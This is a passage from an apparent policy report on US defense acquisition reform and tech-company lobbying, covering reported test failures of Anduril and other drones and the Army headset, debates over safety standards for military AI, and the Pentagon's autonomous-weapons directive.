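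At a book event recorded in Hudson Institute's *Mobilize* (2026), Sankar said that the new buying system should produce "more variance, not less." He argued that rules designed to prevent terrible outcomes also prevent exceptional ones. He pointed out that the United States built 154 types of aircraft in the Second World War, and guessed that only about ten had decided the outcome, though nobody knew in advance which ten.

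This is a good argument for paying for many prototypes, because the military can drop the ones that fail, but a much weaker one for sending many unproven weapons to troops. The military has to identify the failures before it can drop them, so the greater variety Sankar wants would need more, or at least faster, testing.

Sankar does want more test firing. At the same event he said the military should treat missiles as consumables and, when it makes one, plan how to use it up in a test. The factory would then have to build a replacement, which would keep production going. In *Five Proposals for Mobilization*, Sankar and Hart also endorse a think tank's idea for a national network of sites where licensed citizens could test weapons. They also support a proposal for the government to promise to buy billions of dollars' worth of any system that met defined operational measures. Both ideas could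 produce useful evidence, but the guaranteed purchase would be risky unless someone independent checked the results, because a company would win billions of dollars in sales by passing.

Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, made a more moral argument in *The Technological Republic* (2025), which he wrote with Nicholas Zamiska, the company's head of corporate affairs. Karp and Zamiska argue that Silicon Valley owes a "moral debt" to the country that made it rich, and that its engineers have spent their talent on apps instead of defense. Palantir later posted a 22-point version of the book on X that drew 32 million views, Fortune (2026) reported. Semafor reported in *Palantir CTO says US has 'lost deterrence'* (2026) that Sankar made a similar point while promoting his own book, telling reporters that it was in the national interest for AI companies to work with the Pentagon.

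Karp's argument is a reply to the Google employees who thought a company should stay out of warfare. But even if engineers have a duty to help defend their country, they can still refuse a particular project or insist on testing it properly first.

### Andreessen Horowitz's five proposals

Andreessen Horowitz started its campaign in September 2025, while Congress was writing the defense authorization act for 2026. The firm's *Why America Needs Dynamic Defense Reform* (Ulevitch, Boyle and Cronin, 2025) compared military buying to Soviet central planning. Two weeks later, Katherine Boyle, an investor at the firm, and Tim Sheehy, a Republican senator, published an opinion article, *US could lose next major war due to Pentagon's 'broken' acquisition system* (Sheehy and Boyle, 2025), urging Congress to pass the reforms.

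The firm's one-page summary, a16z's *Dynamic Tech Defense Reform*, makes five proposals:

- The Pentagon should buy commercial products by default, unless it documents a need for something made specially for the military.
- One executive should manage a group of related programs, with control over requirements, budgets and purchases.
- Officials should consider a company's past performance only when it was bad, so that new companies would not lose for lack of a record.
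- More companies should count as "nontraditional" contractors, which face fewer accounting rules.
- The Pentagon should reward its buyers for speed, efficiency and new approaches.

The summary does not address weapons testing. The proposal on past performance could still affect safety, because a supplier's record is one of the few things a buyer knows before testing starts. Ignoring a good record helps new companies compete, but it also means treating a supplier with ten years of reliable products the same as one with none.

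Some people in the industry did write about early testing. Jason Brown, a general manager at the autonomy software company Applied Intuition, argued on Andreessen Horowitz's website that the requirements system specifies the final product before anyone has tried a prototype. He wanted the Pentagon to test and improve products in short cycles. GAO has given similar advice, although it also wants official testers to take part from the start.

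Andreessen Horowitz invests in defense start-ups, so it would profit if they won more contracts. Its proposals may still be right, and some would help companies it has no stake in. But an investor can accept the failure of most start-ups if a few become very valuable, while a soldier depends on the one weapon the Army has issued.

### What the companies asked for and what changed

The table sets the main changes beside earlier public requests. Private requests may have come sooner.

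| Date | Change or decision | Earlier public request | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 defense act | Congress lets successful prototypes under other transaction agreements go straight to production | None in these essays and books, which all came later | None to compare |
| March 2025 | Hegseth makes these agreements a default for buying software | Sankar and a software industry coalition, both in 2023 | Close |
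| April 2025 | President Trump orders a first preference for commercial products | Sankar, 2024 | Close, but a 1994 law already favored them |
| 2025 | The Pentagon ends the old joint requirements process | Anduril, 2022; Sankar, 2024 | Close |
| November 2025 | A Pentagon strategy calls for accepting more risk in buying | Sankar, January 2025, asked for a "bias toward speed" | Broad |
| November 2025 | The same strategy promises less test oversight | None in these essays and books | None |
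| 2026 defense act | Congress lets commercial use and testing count as past performance | a16z, 2025 | Partial |
| 2026 defense act | Congress declines to make commercial buying mandatory | a16z, 2025 | Rejected |

In his software order, the Department of Defense's *Directing Modern Software Acquisition to Maximize Lethality* (2025), Hegseth told officials to combine other transaction agreements with commercial solutions openings, in which the Pentagon describes a problem and companies pitch products that might solve it. He also barred the services from adding restrictions beyond what the law required. The order went further than Sankar had in 2023, when he asked officials to become more comfortable with the agreements.

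The White House's *Executive Order 14265* (2025) extended the preference for these agreements from software to military buying in general. Trump told the Pentagon to reward officials for taking "measured and calculated risks" and to consider canceling any major program that was more than 15% late or over budget. He also ordered a review of the joint requirements process within 180 days. The order has no provision on weapons testing.

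Hegseth announced the larger overhaul on November 7, 2025, in a speech to defense and technology executives. He declared the old buying system "dead" (Swabb, Olsen and colleagues, *Defense Acquisition System Reforms*, 2025). The Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* calls for a move "from a culture of compliance to one of speed and execution." It tells officials to favor weapons that meet the military's needs sooner, even if they do not meet every requirement. Like Sankar, the Pentagon wanted to keep good program leaders in place longer and to move money without waiting for Congress.

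The Pentagon promised to invest in test ranges, equipment and staff, and to have fewer "bureaucratic test managers" and more "actual testers." More ranges would help, because programs often have to wait for space. But reviewing a test plan is different work from flying a drone. Without a skilled reviewer, the Army could run many trials on a dry range and learn almost nothing about how a drone performs in fog. Six months earlier, Hegseth had made deep cuts to the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E).

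Companies had complained about software testing in general terms. Albon reported in *In the wake of Hegseth's software memo, experts eye further change* that, in the two weeks after the March order, officials and executives called for wider changes to how the Pentagon develops, tests and pays for software. Those calls were much less specific than a request for fewer people to oversee tests. The change with the most direct effect on testing norms therefore had no clear public request behind it.

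Some parts of the strategy were awkward for the companies. The Pentagon wanted its own mechanics to be able to repair weapons without the supplier, while Anduril had warned against demanding too many data rights. The Pentagon also wanted companies to pay when they lost a bid protest, which is a formal challenge to a contract decision. Stephens had complained that Palantir and SpaceX both had to sue the government for a fair chance at large contracts. A penalty for losing would discourage weak protests, but it would also make it riskier for new companies to challenge contract decisions.

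Congress gave Andreessen Horowitz only part of what it wanted. *Defense Acquisition Reform*, the firm's own account, counts portfolio management, easier commercial buying and the new rule on past performance as victories. The firm had proposed limiting past performance to bad ratings. Congress instead let companies use commercial work and testing as evidence. This is a sensible compromise for choosing a supplier, but a product that works well for commercial customers may still fail under jamming or when exhausted troops use it.

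Congress also refused to require commercial buying wherever possible, or to widen the definition of a nontraditional contractor as far as Andreessen Horowitz wanted. The firm plans to ask for both again in the 2027 act.

### The growth of other transaction agreements

NASA first used other transaction agreements in the 1950s, during the space race. Their rapid growth at the Pentagon began at the Silicon Valley office that Ash Carter opened in 2015. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Lauren Dailey, a procurement specialist at the office, noticed an amendment of fewer than 150 words in the 2016 defense act. It let the Pentagon turn a successful prototype agreement directly into a production contract.

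This mattered because many start-ups ran out of money between building a prototype and winning a large order, a period companies call the "valley of death." The new power spared them a second competition and much of the accounting that the Pentagon normally uses to check whether a price is fair. Dailey's office paired the agreements with commercial solutions openings, which officials regard as competitive even though they do not use traditional bidding.

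The Pentagon made about 1,700 awards under these agreements in 2019 and 7,400 in 2024. The 2024 awards were worth $18 billion, an average of about $2.4 million each. Follow-on production agreements rose from $1.2 billion in 2021 to $2.2 billion in 2024, about 12% of that year's total. Most of the money in 2024, the year before Hegseth's order, still went to research and prototypes.

The companies' public requests came too late to have started the growth. The earliest one that the *Bulletin* lists is Eric Schmidt's 2018 testimony to the House, in which he praised the agreements. By then, Congress had already allowed the agreements to lead to production, and Carter's staff had started using that authority. Sankar and the software coalition asked for wider use in 2023, and Andreessen Horowitz promoted the agreements in 2025. The requests may have encouraged officials to use the agreements more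 often, and Hegseth to make them a default.

Frank Kendall, who ran Pentagon buying under President Obama, encouraged the agreements in some cases but also saw a risk of corruption and badly written contracts. A badly written contract can weaken safety as well as waste money, for example by failing to give testers access to a drone's data.

### Lobbying, appointments and research institutes

The *Bulletin* points out that the newer companies still spend much less on political influence than the primes. Spending alone therefore doesn't seem to have decided policy, or the primes should have been able to protect the old system. But they may not have tried very hard, since longer contracts and lighter accounting rules would help them too.

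The new companies' spending on lobbying has grown quickly, however. The *Bulletin* counted defense lobbying by nine technology companies that had recent Pentagon AI awards or large stakes in companies that did. Their annual spending rose from about $650,000 to $7.7 million over a decade. In the last fiscal year, the Pentagon set aside more than $5.8 billion for its work with those companies, or roughly $750 for every dollar of lobbying.

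That ratio is not a return on investment, because the Pentagon would have bought cloud computing and AI from some of these companies even if they had never hired a lobbyist. A company that already expects large contracts also has more reason to lobby and more money to do it with, so contracts may lead to lobbying as well as result from it. Donations raise the same problem, because companies often give to politicians who already agree with them.

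Appointments give the industry a more direct role. Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg, who later ordered Maven's wider adoption, had run a private equity firm that invests heavily in companies with Pentagon contracts. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, came from Scale AI, a defense AI company. In summer 2026 the Pentagon appointed 15 people to its Defense Policy Board, including Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, and Theo Wold of Palantir. Sankar joined the Army as an officer in a new unit of technology executives, along with current or former executives from Meta and OpenAI.

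Officials who come from industry can spot a bad software contract that a career official might miss, but they may also see the Pentagon's problems as their industry sees them. Recusal, in which officials step aside from decisions that affect their own financial interests, only partly solves this problem. An official can stay out of a former employer's contracts and still help write general rules that favor companies like it.

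The industry's ideas also spread through research institutes. Sankar joined the board of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, in 2024. At the 2026 book event there, he praised Hudson's work on the joint requirements process and said that the government had put it into policy. He and Hart also wrote that the policy experts William Greenwalt and Dan Patt had called for abolishing the process only six months before Hegseth abolished it.

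The timing and the close match make this one of the better cases for outside influence. But the credit comes from a company executive who helps govern the institute, not from Hegseth or his staff. Sankar's position does not show that Palantir paid for the research or chose its conclusions, but it does mean that officials should not treat his recommendations and Hudson's as fully independent when they agree.

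### Why officials wanted speed anyway

Defense secretaries were making similar arguments long before Palantir and Anduril had much influence. On September 10, 2001, Donald Rumsfeld declared war on the Pentagon's bureaucracy. Terrorists attacked the building the next day, and the department turned its attention to the wars that followed. Carter went to Stanford in 2015 to win back technology companies, before Palantir sued the Army for the chance to compete and before Anduril existed.

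Moshe Schwartz's *Department of War Acquisition Reform* (2026) says that the ideas in Hegseth's strategy are not new. *Pentagon, Congress Push Military Acquisition Changes*, in Arms Control Today, says that civilian officials, military chiefs, Congress and contractors have long competed for influence over what the Pentagon buys.

Some lawmakers had drafted the changes before Andreessen Horowitz started its campaign. Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, presents his own bill and policy paper on buying reform in *Senate Hearing 119-309*. Sankar praised both in his testimony in January 2025. According to American Affairs, the bill would have put a single executive in charge of each group of programs, and Andreessen Horowitz asked for the same eight months later. The firm's summary lists the sections of the House and Senate bills that already contained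 its proposals. Investors may have helped shape those sections in private, but the public campaign could at most have helped keep them in the bills.

Shared wording can also mislead about who influenced whom. Sankar's essay and the Pentagon's strategy both describe an industry that shrank from 51 prime contractors to five, but Sankar took those numbers from a 2022 Pentagon report, so the match doesn't show that officials copied him.

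The war in Ukraine also gave officials a reason to buy weapons faster, one they could see for themselves and companies did not need to invent. It was the first large war in which both sides used drones on a huge scale, and Toh and Ayoub list it among the reasons for the Pentagon's new spending on autonomous weapons. Hegseth ordered the Army to put drones in every division by 2027. Ukraine also used up ammunition far faster than American factories could replace it.

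The companies probably had more influence over who would benefit from the reforms than over the decision to move faster. The provisions that let commercial work count as past performance and ease accounting rules for nontraditional contractors closely fit the needs of new technology companies and their investors, who openly and repeatedly asked for this kind of help. A general desire for speed does not explain these provisions, because Congress could have sped up purchases from the prime contractors instead.

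### Whether faster buying makes troops safer

The strongest reason to buy faster is that delay also harms people. In a 2020 book that the *Bulletin* quotes, Anduril's Christian Brose described watching service members switch between a dozen chat windows and copy information by hand from one machine to another, work he called slow and prone to error. A commander waiting for that information may miss a threat or act on an old location. Keeping the existing equipment is therefore not necessarily safer, particularly if nobody measures its errors as carefully as those of the new software.

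Even simple equipment can take years to buy. The Army spent more than a decade and $580 million replacing one type of pistol, according to *American Affairs*. By contrast, the military quickly developed heavily armored vehicles to protect soldiers from roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan. Sankar and Hart also point to the late 1970s, when a small Pentagon team under William Perry pushed forward stealth aircraft, satellite navigation and precision-guided weapons. These examples show that the government can move quickly when a senior official makes a project a priority, but not which checks it can safely remove.

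Advocates also warn that the United States would run out of ammunition in a war with China. Their estimates range from about a week for some important types to three or four weeks for the overall stock. In *Rebuilding the Arsenal of Democracy*, Brose (2024) told a House committee that the defense industry had failed to keep pace with its rivals. A missile shortage seriously endangers troops, but much of it is a production problem. The Pentagon can order more missiles of types that have already passed their tests, and sign longer contracts so that factories expand, without weakening the tests for new weapons.

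Erin Dumbacher, a researcher at the Council on Foreign Relations, also doubts that bureaucracy explains most of the delay. She told the *Bulletin* that the Pentagon fell behind largely because it spent so much of its money and attention on the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. If she is right, faster contracts would help less than Sankar expects, since officials would still have to decide which future war to prepare for.

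Elke Schwarz, who studies military AI at Queen Mary University of London, objects to the values behind the campaign. She argues that the Pentagon has adopted venture capital's habits of constant revision, rapid growth and high tolerance for risk, and that these habits make investors rich. She warns that "move fast and break things" is a bad motto for a conscientious military. Investment in defense technology rose from about $27 billion in 2024 to $49 billion in 2025, so many investors now need the Pentagon to place large orders soon. Some of their companies may deserve those orders, but the need for a quick return gives even good companies a reason to treat a long test as an obstacle.

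Hegseth defended the overhaul by saying the Pentagon would "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," meaning it would accept more failed projects and wasted money so that troops faced less danger. The U.S. Army's *Department of War Overhauls Acquisition to Speed New Technology to Troops* also says the new approach does not mean cutting corners. The trade Hegseth described is reasonable when the Pentagon pays for five prototypes and throws four away. But skipping trials that would reveal a fault, in order to save time, does not reduce the danger to troops, because they will then discover the fault in combat.

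## Test failures in drones and headsets, and how companies answered them

Most of the failed weapons tests that journalists reported in 2025 involved Anduril, whose executives had long urged the Pentagon to buy finished products faster. Anduril replied that constant testing brings constant failures, and that this is how engineers improve a weapon quickly. That explains why a crash on a test range isn't necessarily a scandal, but it doesn't show how reliable the weapon is when troops receive it.

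### Drone boats off California

In May 2025 the Navy held an exercise off California with unmanned boats from BlackSea Technologies. More than a dozen ran Lattice, Anduril's software for directing many unmanned machines at once. These boats failed to follow instructions and automatically went idle, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, which summarized a Wall Street Journal story from that November. Sailors warned of a safety breach and a possible threat to life, according to another summary, dev.ua's *Miltech startup Anduril's autonomous weapon fails in combat testing*.

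Anduril gave a milder account, which Chomsky quotes at length in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. The company said a software fault had forced crews to tow several boats to shore, and that it fixed the fault before testing resumed. It argued that large exercises are the right place for such problems to appear because they combine systems built on different assumptions. Going idle may also have been the safest response for a malfunctioning boat, though a dozen idle boats would be of little use in a battle.

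Toh and Ayoub write that this exercise led to a safety stand-down, a pause to review what went wrong. But the stand-down that the Navy confirmed publicly followed a different accident, on June 23. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* reported that a drone boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the towboat, throwing its captain into the water. The Navy blamed an "inadvertent command" but did not say whether a person or a machine had sent it.

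That boat was running software from another contractor, L3Harris, according to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, which Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026) excerpts. An operator on the dock had accidentally switched off a safety lock, and the boat went into autonomous mode. In that mode it had to stay 80 meters away from every other object, including the towboat it was tied to. The captain had no way to take control.

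L3Harris replied that the operator was not its employee and that its software had a proven ability to control many kinds of unmanned equipment. Neither point explains why one mistaken message could start a boat under tow. The repairs addressed that problem by giving the boats a physical button to block accidental commands and a clearer display of their operating mode. Rival companies also began to share safety lessons.

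Two drone boats then collided in July. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents involved software failures and human error, according to an extract in OODA Loop.

### Crashes in Air Force and Army tests

Anduril has described its Altius drone, which can carry out surveillance or deliver munitions, as ready for battle. In November 2025 an Air Force plane released one over Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, and it fell 8,000 feet to the ground. A second Altius spiraled down in another test soon afterward. Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* revealed both crashes, citing an Air Force test summary.

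An Anduril spokesperson called the crashes "isolated examples" among hundreds of tests and said Altius had flown for more than 2,000 hours. She did not give the results of those flights, and Reuters could not find out how many had failed. Flying hours are also a poor measure of whether a drone launches safely, because 500 four-hour flights would total 2,000 hours no matter how many other launches had ended in a crash.

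On the day of the Air Force test, the Pentagon announced that it would buy up to $50 million more of the drones, without waiting for the result. But the contract also covered testing and training, so some of the money may help to find faults.

The other crash happened in January 2025, during an Army exercise at Hohenfels in Germany, when a Ghost X, a drone that looks like a miniature helicopter, spun out of control and came down near soldiers. An Instagram account run by an Army veteran posted a video of the crash. Anduril said that a rotor problem caused the crash, that it fixed the problem, and that soldiers then flew the drone successfully in the same exercise.

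An Army spokesman partly supported Anduril, telling Reuters that Ghost X had performed strongly in cold, hot and high-altitude conditions but that its power management needed work in extreme cold. Anduril made the much larger claim that one brigade had performed "300 percent more effectively" than units without the drone. Even if that is right, it doesn't show how Ghost X compares with its competitors or how often it crashes, which an army choosing between drones would want to know.

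### American drones in Ukraine

American start-ups began sending drones to Ukraine after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. Toh and Ayoub found that many of the drones could not fly as far as advertised or carry enough cargo or munitions, and that Russian jamming disrupted their software and satellite navigation.

Anduril sent about 40 of its original Ghost drones to Ukraine early in the war. Four people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the drones struggled against jamming and frustrated Ukrainian soldiers. One person with direct knowledge said Anduril had misjudged the effects of jamming and terrain. The company's spokesperson answered that "everyone was having problems" with jamming. Anduril said that electronic warfare had cut the effective hit rate of many drones to between 10 and 15%. The company placed engineers alongside Ukrainian units, redesigned the Ghost and delivered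 the Ghost X in December 2023. It says the new model later met performance standards in Ukraine and in US government jamming tests.

Reports disagree about how well Anduril's Altius drones have performed in Ukraine. Ukraine's security service, the SBU, stopped using them in 2024 because they often lost communications and could not hit their targets, according to razomua.media's *Ukraine Rejects Anduril Drones Over Technical Problems*. Palmer Luckey, Anduril's founder, said in March 2025 that Altius drones had destroyed Russian targets worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Britain's defense ministry, which arranged a later delivery, said the Ukrainian Navy was satisfied with the drones.

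These statements could all be true, because a drone that usually misses can still destroy something expensive, and the later Altius drones may have been better. Ukraine's armed forces will not discuss how well weapons perform, so outsiders cannot calculate a hit rate.

### The Army's headset

The Integrated Visual Augmentation System is a headset that displays digital information over what a soldier sees. Recent versions also use AI to detect and classify objects. In 2021 the Army awarded Microsoft a contract worth up to $22 billion to develop the headset.

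The Pentagon's inspector general audited the program in April 2022 and found that officials had not defined clear measures of whether soldiers would accept the headset. Without a minimum score, the Army could collect soldiers' comments and still have no agreed way to decide whether the headset had passed.

Representative Robert Wittman disclosed at a congressional hearing in 2023 that most soldiers who used the headset had reported at least one physical impairment. Their complaints included dizziness, nausea, eye strain and tunnel vision. The program had cost about $1.5 billion by then. Toh and Ayoub do not quote a reply from Microsoft. Anduril took over as lead contractor in 2025, and by March 2026 the Army still had not chosen an effective prototype.

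Microsoft was responsible for the headset, but the Army failed to define what counted as acceptable. A customer who spends that much should decide in advance how many soldiers can become nauseated before the headset is unacceptable.

### A battlefield network with security flaws

The Army's Next Generation Command and Control network, which Anduril and Palantir helped build, connects sensors, maps and commanders. It had security flaws, and Reuters (2025) reported on October 3 that an Army memo rated it "very high risk." The flaws are a safety failure too, because an intruder who can read or change what commanders see could cause an attack on the wrong target.

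Two days earlier, Breaking Defense had reported that the Army said it had mitigated the "critical" deficiencies in the early prototype. Anduril said that security reviews had found the vulnerabilities in a test environment and that engineers had corrected them within weeks. Neither statement identifies every flaw or shows that outsiders checked the repairs.

By November soldiers were using the network in an exercise called Ivy Sting 2. A Ghost X drone sent live video to AI models that picked out T-72 tanks, according to ASDNews' *How NGC2 Is Expanding the Battlefield Network at Ivy Sting 2* (2025). The Army's early review had served its purpose by finding serious flaws in a prototype before the Army relied on it in combat.

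### When frequent failure is a sign of learning

Anduril wrote in a November 2025 blog post that "we do fail … a lot." It compared its crashes to explosions of SpaceX's Starship and said that more than 200 engineers ran thousands of tests a year at six sites. Hart, who wrote *Mobilize* with Palantir's Shyam Sankar, also defended testing weapons until they fail. She argued that an explosion on a test range is better than one on the battlefield, and that this method helped the United States outpace the Soviet Union in the Cold War.

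The argument is sound if the test takes place where a failure is unlikely to hurt anyone, engineers record the fault and find its cause, and they test the repaired weapon again before troops depend on it. Anduril's Fury, a large drone designed to fly beside crewed fighter jets, illustrates the first condition. The Daily Wire's *Crashed Drones From Defense Startup Highlight American Ingenuity, Not Failure* reports that a nail damaged its engine during a ground test. The same damage in the air could have destroyed the aircraft.

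| Failure | Who encountered it | Reported response | Reported evidence of a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghost in Ukraine, from 2022 | Troops in combat | Redesign as Ghost X | Anduril says it passed US jamming tests |
| Headset, 2022 to 2023 | Soldiers in trials | New lead contractor in 2025 | No effective prototype by March 2026 |
| Ghost X in Germany, January 2025 | Soldiers in an exercise | Rotor repair | Anduril says soldiers flew it again |
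| Lattice boats, May 2025 | Sailors in an exercise | Software repair | Anduril says testing resumed |
| Army network, 2025 | Security reviewers | Repairs within weeks | Army says it mitigated critical flaws |
| Altius in Florida, November 2025 | Air Force testers | No specific repair in Reuters' account | None in Reuters' account |

Much of the evidence for these repairs comes from the company that made them. In a blog post, Anduril describes a separate Altius trial in which a software fault made the launch tube recoil dangerously. The company stopped the demonstration, found the fault and reported that "two days later, Altius flew successfully." That was a quick and sensible response, but one good flight shows only that the repair can work. Using the same calculation as for the hypothetical attack drone, one success in one trial rules out only failure rates above 95%, with 95% confidence.

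For the same reason, good results from small tests are weak evidence. NextGen Defense reported that Lattice hit four targets in four attempts during a week-long trial in Arizona, and that the Army selected it to control weapons used against drones. Four successes in four attempts is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 53%. The Army may have had other evidence for its choice.

Learning from failures does not prove that a system is reliable, because each repair creates a version that earlier flights did not test. A company that improves its software every week therefore needs to stop at some point and test one version many times. Losey (2025) reported in *Anduril nears first drone wingman flight, promises early autonomy* that, before Fury's first flight, Anduril said flying it semi-autonomously from the start would let it "leapfrog" parts of the testing process. This could save time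 if early flights produce the same evidence sooner, but if Anduril skips a trial altogether, it loses the information that trial would have provided.

The fast-learning argument is weakest in Ukraine, where soldiers discovered the Ghost drone's limits in combat. Anduril could not have reproduced every Russian jammer in advance, and the drones' users had urgent reasons to accept imperfect equipment. But satellite navigation jamming was foreseeable, so testers could have looked for at least some of these problems on a test range.

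Anduril defends early use by arguing that an "85 percent solution" now is infinitely better than an unachievable perfect one that arrives too late. That may be right for a surveillance drone, since a blurred picture can be better than none. For an attack drone, it depends on whether the other 15% means missing features, which would be tolerable, or hitting the wrong vehicle in 15% of attacks, which would not. Anduril probably meant missing features, but a company could use the same slogan to excuse either.

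Frequent failures do not guarantee fast progress either. After an explosion at its rocket motor plant, Anduril insisted that the work was on track. The Next Web (2026) reported that, according to Wired's sources, the company had planned to begin mass production in July 2025 and still had not a year later.

Anduril also attacked the coverage, suggesting that competitors had supplied the stories. Its chief executive, Brian Schimpf, told Semafor that "this is what happens when you disrupt an industry." Rivals may well have tipped off reporters, but the Air Force wrote the summary of the Altius crashes, and a source's motive does not change whether a drone crashed. Rivals can also expose real faults, as in 1959, when competition between the Army and the Air Force helped Congress learn about Bomarc's weaknesses.

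Anduril has become somewhat more open. In November 2025 Luckey asked his followers on X whether the company should share more behind-the-scenes material. Two days later it posted a video of its new Omen drone crashing, captioned "developmental learnings." But a company that chooses which crashes to publish can appear candid without revealing how often its products fail. A table of attempts, failures and causes for each version would be more useful than a video, and the Pentagon could publish one with sensitive details removed.

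Anduril does not seem to have lost much business over the bad publicity. In June 2026 the Air Force chose Anduril and General Atomics to build its first drone wingmen (Novelly, 2026, *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen*). The contract doesn't show that Anduril's public defense persuaded anyone, because Hegseth had already told officials to accept more risk in buying, and the Air Force had its own test data on the aircraft.

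### The "safety co-option" argument

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) make the broader accusation that AI developers and some AI safety organizations have replaced the risk limits engineers use for other dangerous systems with vaguer standards of their own. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group.

Engineers can estimate how likely a nuclear reactor is to kill someone, but they also need to know how much risk is acceptable. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the risks people accept in everyday life. He thought experts in a democracy should measure the risk and let society decide how much to tolerate.

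Engineers express such limits as numbers. The safety integrity level, for example, is a scale for protective functions such as an automatic shutdown. At the lowest level, the function may fail 1% to 10% of the times it is needed, and at the highest, 0.001% to 0.01%. Demonstrating even a 0.01% rate through testing alone would take about 30,000 trials without a failure, so engineers also study the design to work out how one fault could lead to another.

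Khlaaf and Myers West argue that no public body has set comparable limits for AI, and that companies have filled the gap by giving familiar terms different meanings. In traditional engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific environment. They object that AI laboratories build theirs around claims such as that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe," without giving a number or defining the words. They make a similar complaint about red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model produce harmful output. Red-teaming can reveal problems, but it does not show that the model is safe for choosing targets.

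Khlaaf and Myers West also object to testing a model's general capabilities. They want military AI to meet the kind of test aviation regulators use, which checks a particular aircraft design against specific requirements. Companies, they say, use fear of losing an AI race with China to justify lower standards. They also criticize the Pentagon's Task Force Lima, which studied generative AI, for assessing models' general capabilities instead of applying established military safety methods. The Pentagon followed the task force with a new office for "rapid user-centric experimentation."

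The June boat accident is good evidence for their engineering advice. Keeping 80 meters from other objects is a sensible rule on the open sea, but it was dangerous for a boat tied to another one. A general test of how well the software steered would probably have missed this. In a traditional hazard analysis, engineers consider what would happen if each function came on at the wrong time, which might have led them to install the button before the accident.

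But the incidents do not show that AI developers displaced an older standard. Khlaaf and Myers West are mainly concerned with foundation models, which developers train on huge amounts of data for many different tasks. The known causes of the boat and drone failures were more ordinary, including a bad rotor, a nail, jamming and a mistaken command. The headset program lacked a clear measure of acceptance, but the inspector general blamed program officials, not Microsoft, for that.

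Their case is stronger for generative AI. The military is already using it, but the Pentagon's 2024 testing manual excludes it until better testing methods exist. A company's own evaluation may therefore be the most detailed evidence available, and officials can be tempted to treat it as proof of safety for a military use the company never tested. This would lower the standard even if the company never asked for a lower one.

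They propose public deliberation about acceptable risk, which they admit could take years or decades. The Pentagon could set a pass mark for each weapon sooner, by writing a maximum rate of wrong targets into the contract before testing starts and requiring the company to meet it again after a major update. This would stop a company and a hurried program manager from choosing the pass mark after seeing the results, though it would not settle how much risk a democracy should accept.

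### Older weapons also failed

Defenders of the new companies can fairly point out that traditional weapons often failed too. Bomarc missed in its only early attempt against a supersonic target. Two of eleven Atlas test flights failed, and the missile still entered service. A few crashed drones do not show that standards have fallen, especially since cheap drones allow engineers to run many more tests than expensive missiles do. Anduril is also not the only drone maker with problems. Jeans describes accidents at Shield AI in *Drone crashes and severed fingers*.

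Hart also complains that Cold War reporters understood the value of failure better than today's reporters do. The Sergeant York gun is a counterexample, because journalists attacked it for years.

The Sergeant York gun's history also shows why pointing to old failures is a poor defense of new ones. Realistic tests exposed the gun's faults before any soldier had to fight with it, whereas troops discovered the M16 rifle's faults in combat. The office that judged the Sergeant York now has far fewer people to run the same check on drones.

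## The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons and what companies say about them

Pentagon Directive 3000.09 governs whether the military may let a drone pick vehicles to attack by itself. That decision comes before testing, which measures how often the drone picks the wrong vehicle. The directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a person to approve every shot, but executives at companies that make these weapons have often talked as if it did one or the other.

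### What the directive requires

The Department of Defense's current directive on autonomous weapons is *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Its central rule is that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The directive does not define "appropriate". An operator has no time to approve each shot when a ship's gun is shooting down missiles, but may have plenty when a drone is hunting tanks near a village. A commander can also exercise judgment by deciding where and when to launch a weapon, without approving each strike.

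Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development starts: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check, among other things, that:

- the design lets people exercise that judgment in the way the military plans to use the weapon
- the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator
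- the design and the plan for using it take account of risks to anyone or anything that is not a target
- there is a plan for realistic tests, with a standard that reflects how much harm a mistaken attack could do
- lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

The weapon needs a second approval before fielding, and for this one the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research among the approving officials. They now need results as well as plans. Trials must have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it doesn't work as intended, and someone must be monitoring for changes in its surroundings or data that could make it fail.

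A working group advises the reviewers. All its members are government employees or serving troops, so companies have no seat on it. They can still lobby its members.

The Army cannot avoid the second review by calling its drone a prototype, because the directive counts any operational use as fielding, however the Army bought the drone. The directive's testing rules also apply to weapons that DOT&E does not oversee. That helps with cheap drones, but it leaves each service to judge its own weapons. The directive also makes DOT&E responsible for developing standards for realistic testing of autonomous weapons, and the office now has far fewer people.

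Several kinds of weapons need no senior review. The largest group is semi-autonomous weapons. Another is defensive weapons that fire at objects such as missiles and drones, but not at people, under the supervision of an operator who can stop the weapon. In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review, but the Pentagon must now report waivers to Congress.

Outsiders know little about how strict the reviews are. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet required a review, according to Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on these weapons. When campaigners asked again in January 2023, an official declined to discuss individual weapons. The 2019 answer could mean that the Pentagon was not building such weapons, or that the exemptions covered everything it was building.

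### One drone, with and without confirmation

Suppose an Army attack drone sends a soldier a picture of each vehicle it finds, and strikes only if the soldier confirms the target. The drone is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. Its software may find, track and identify vehicles, rank them and time the shot, as long as a person decides which ones to attack.

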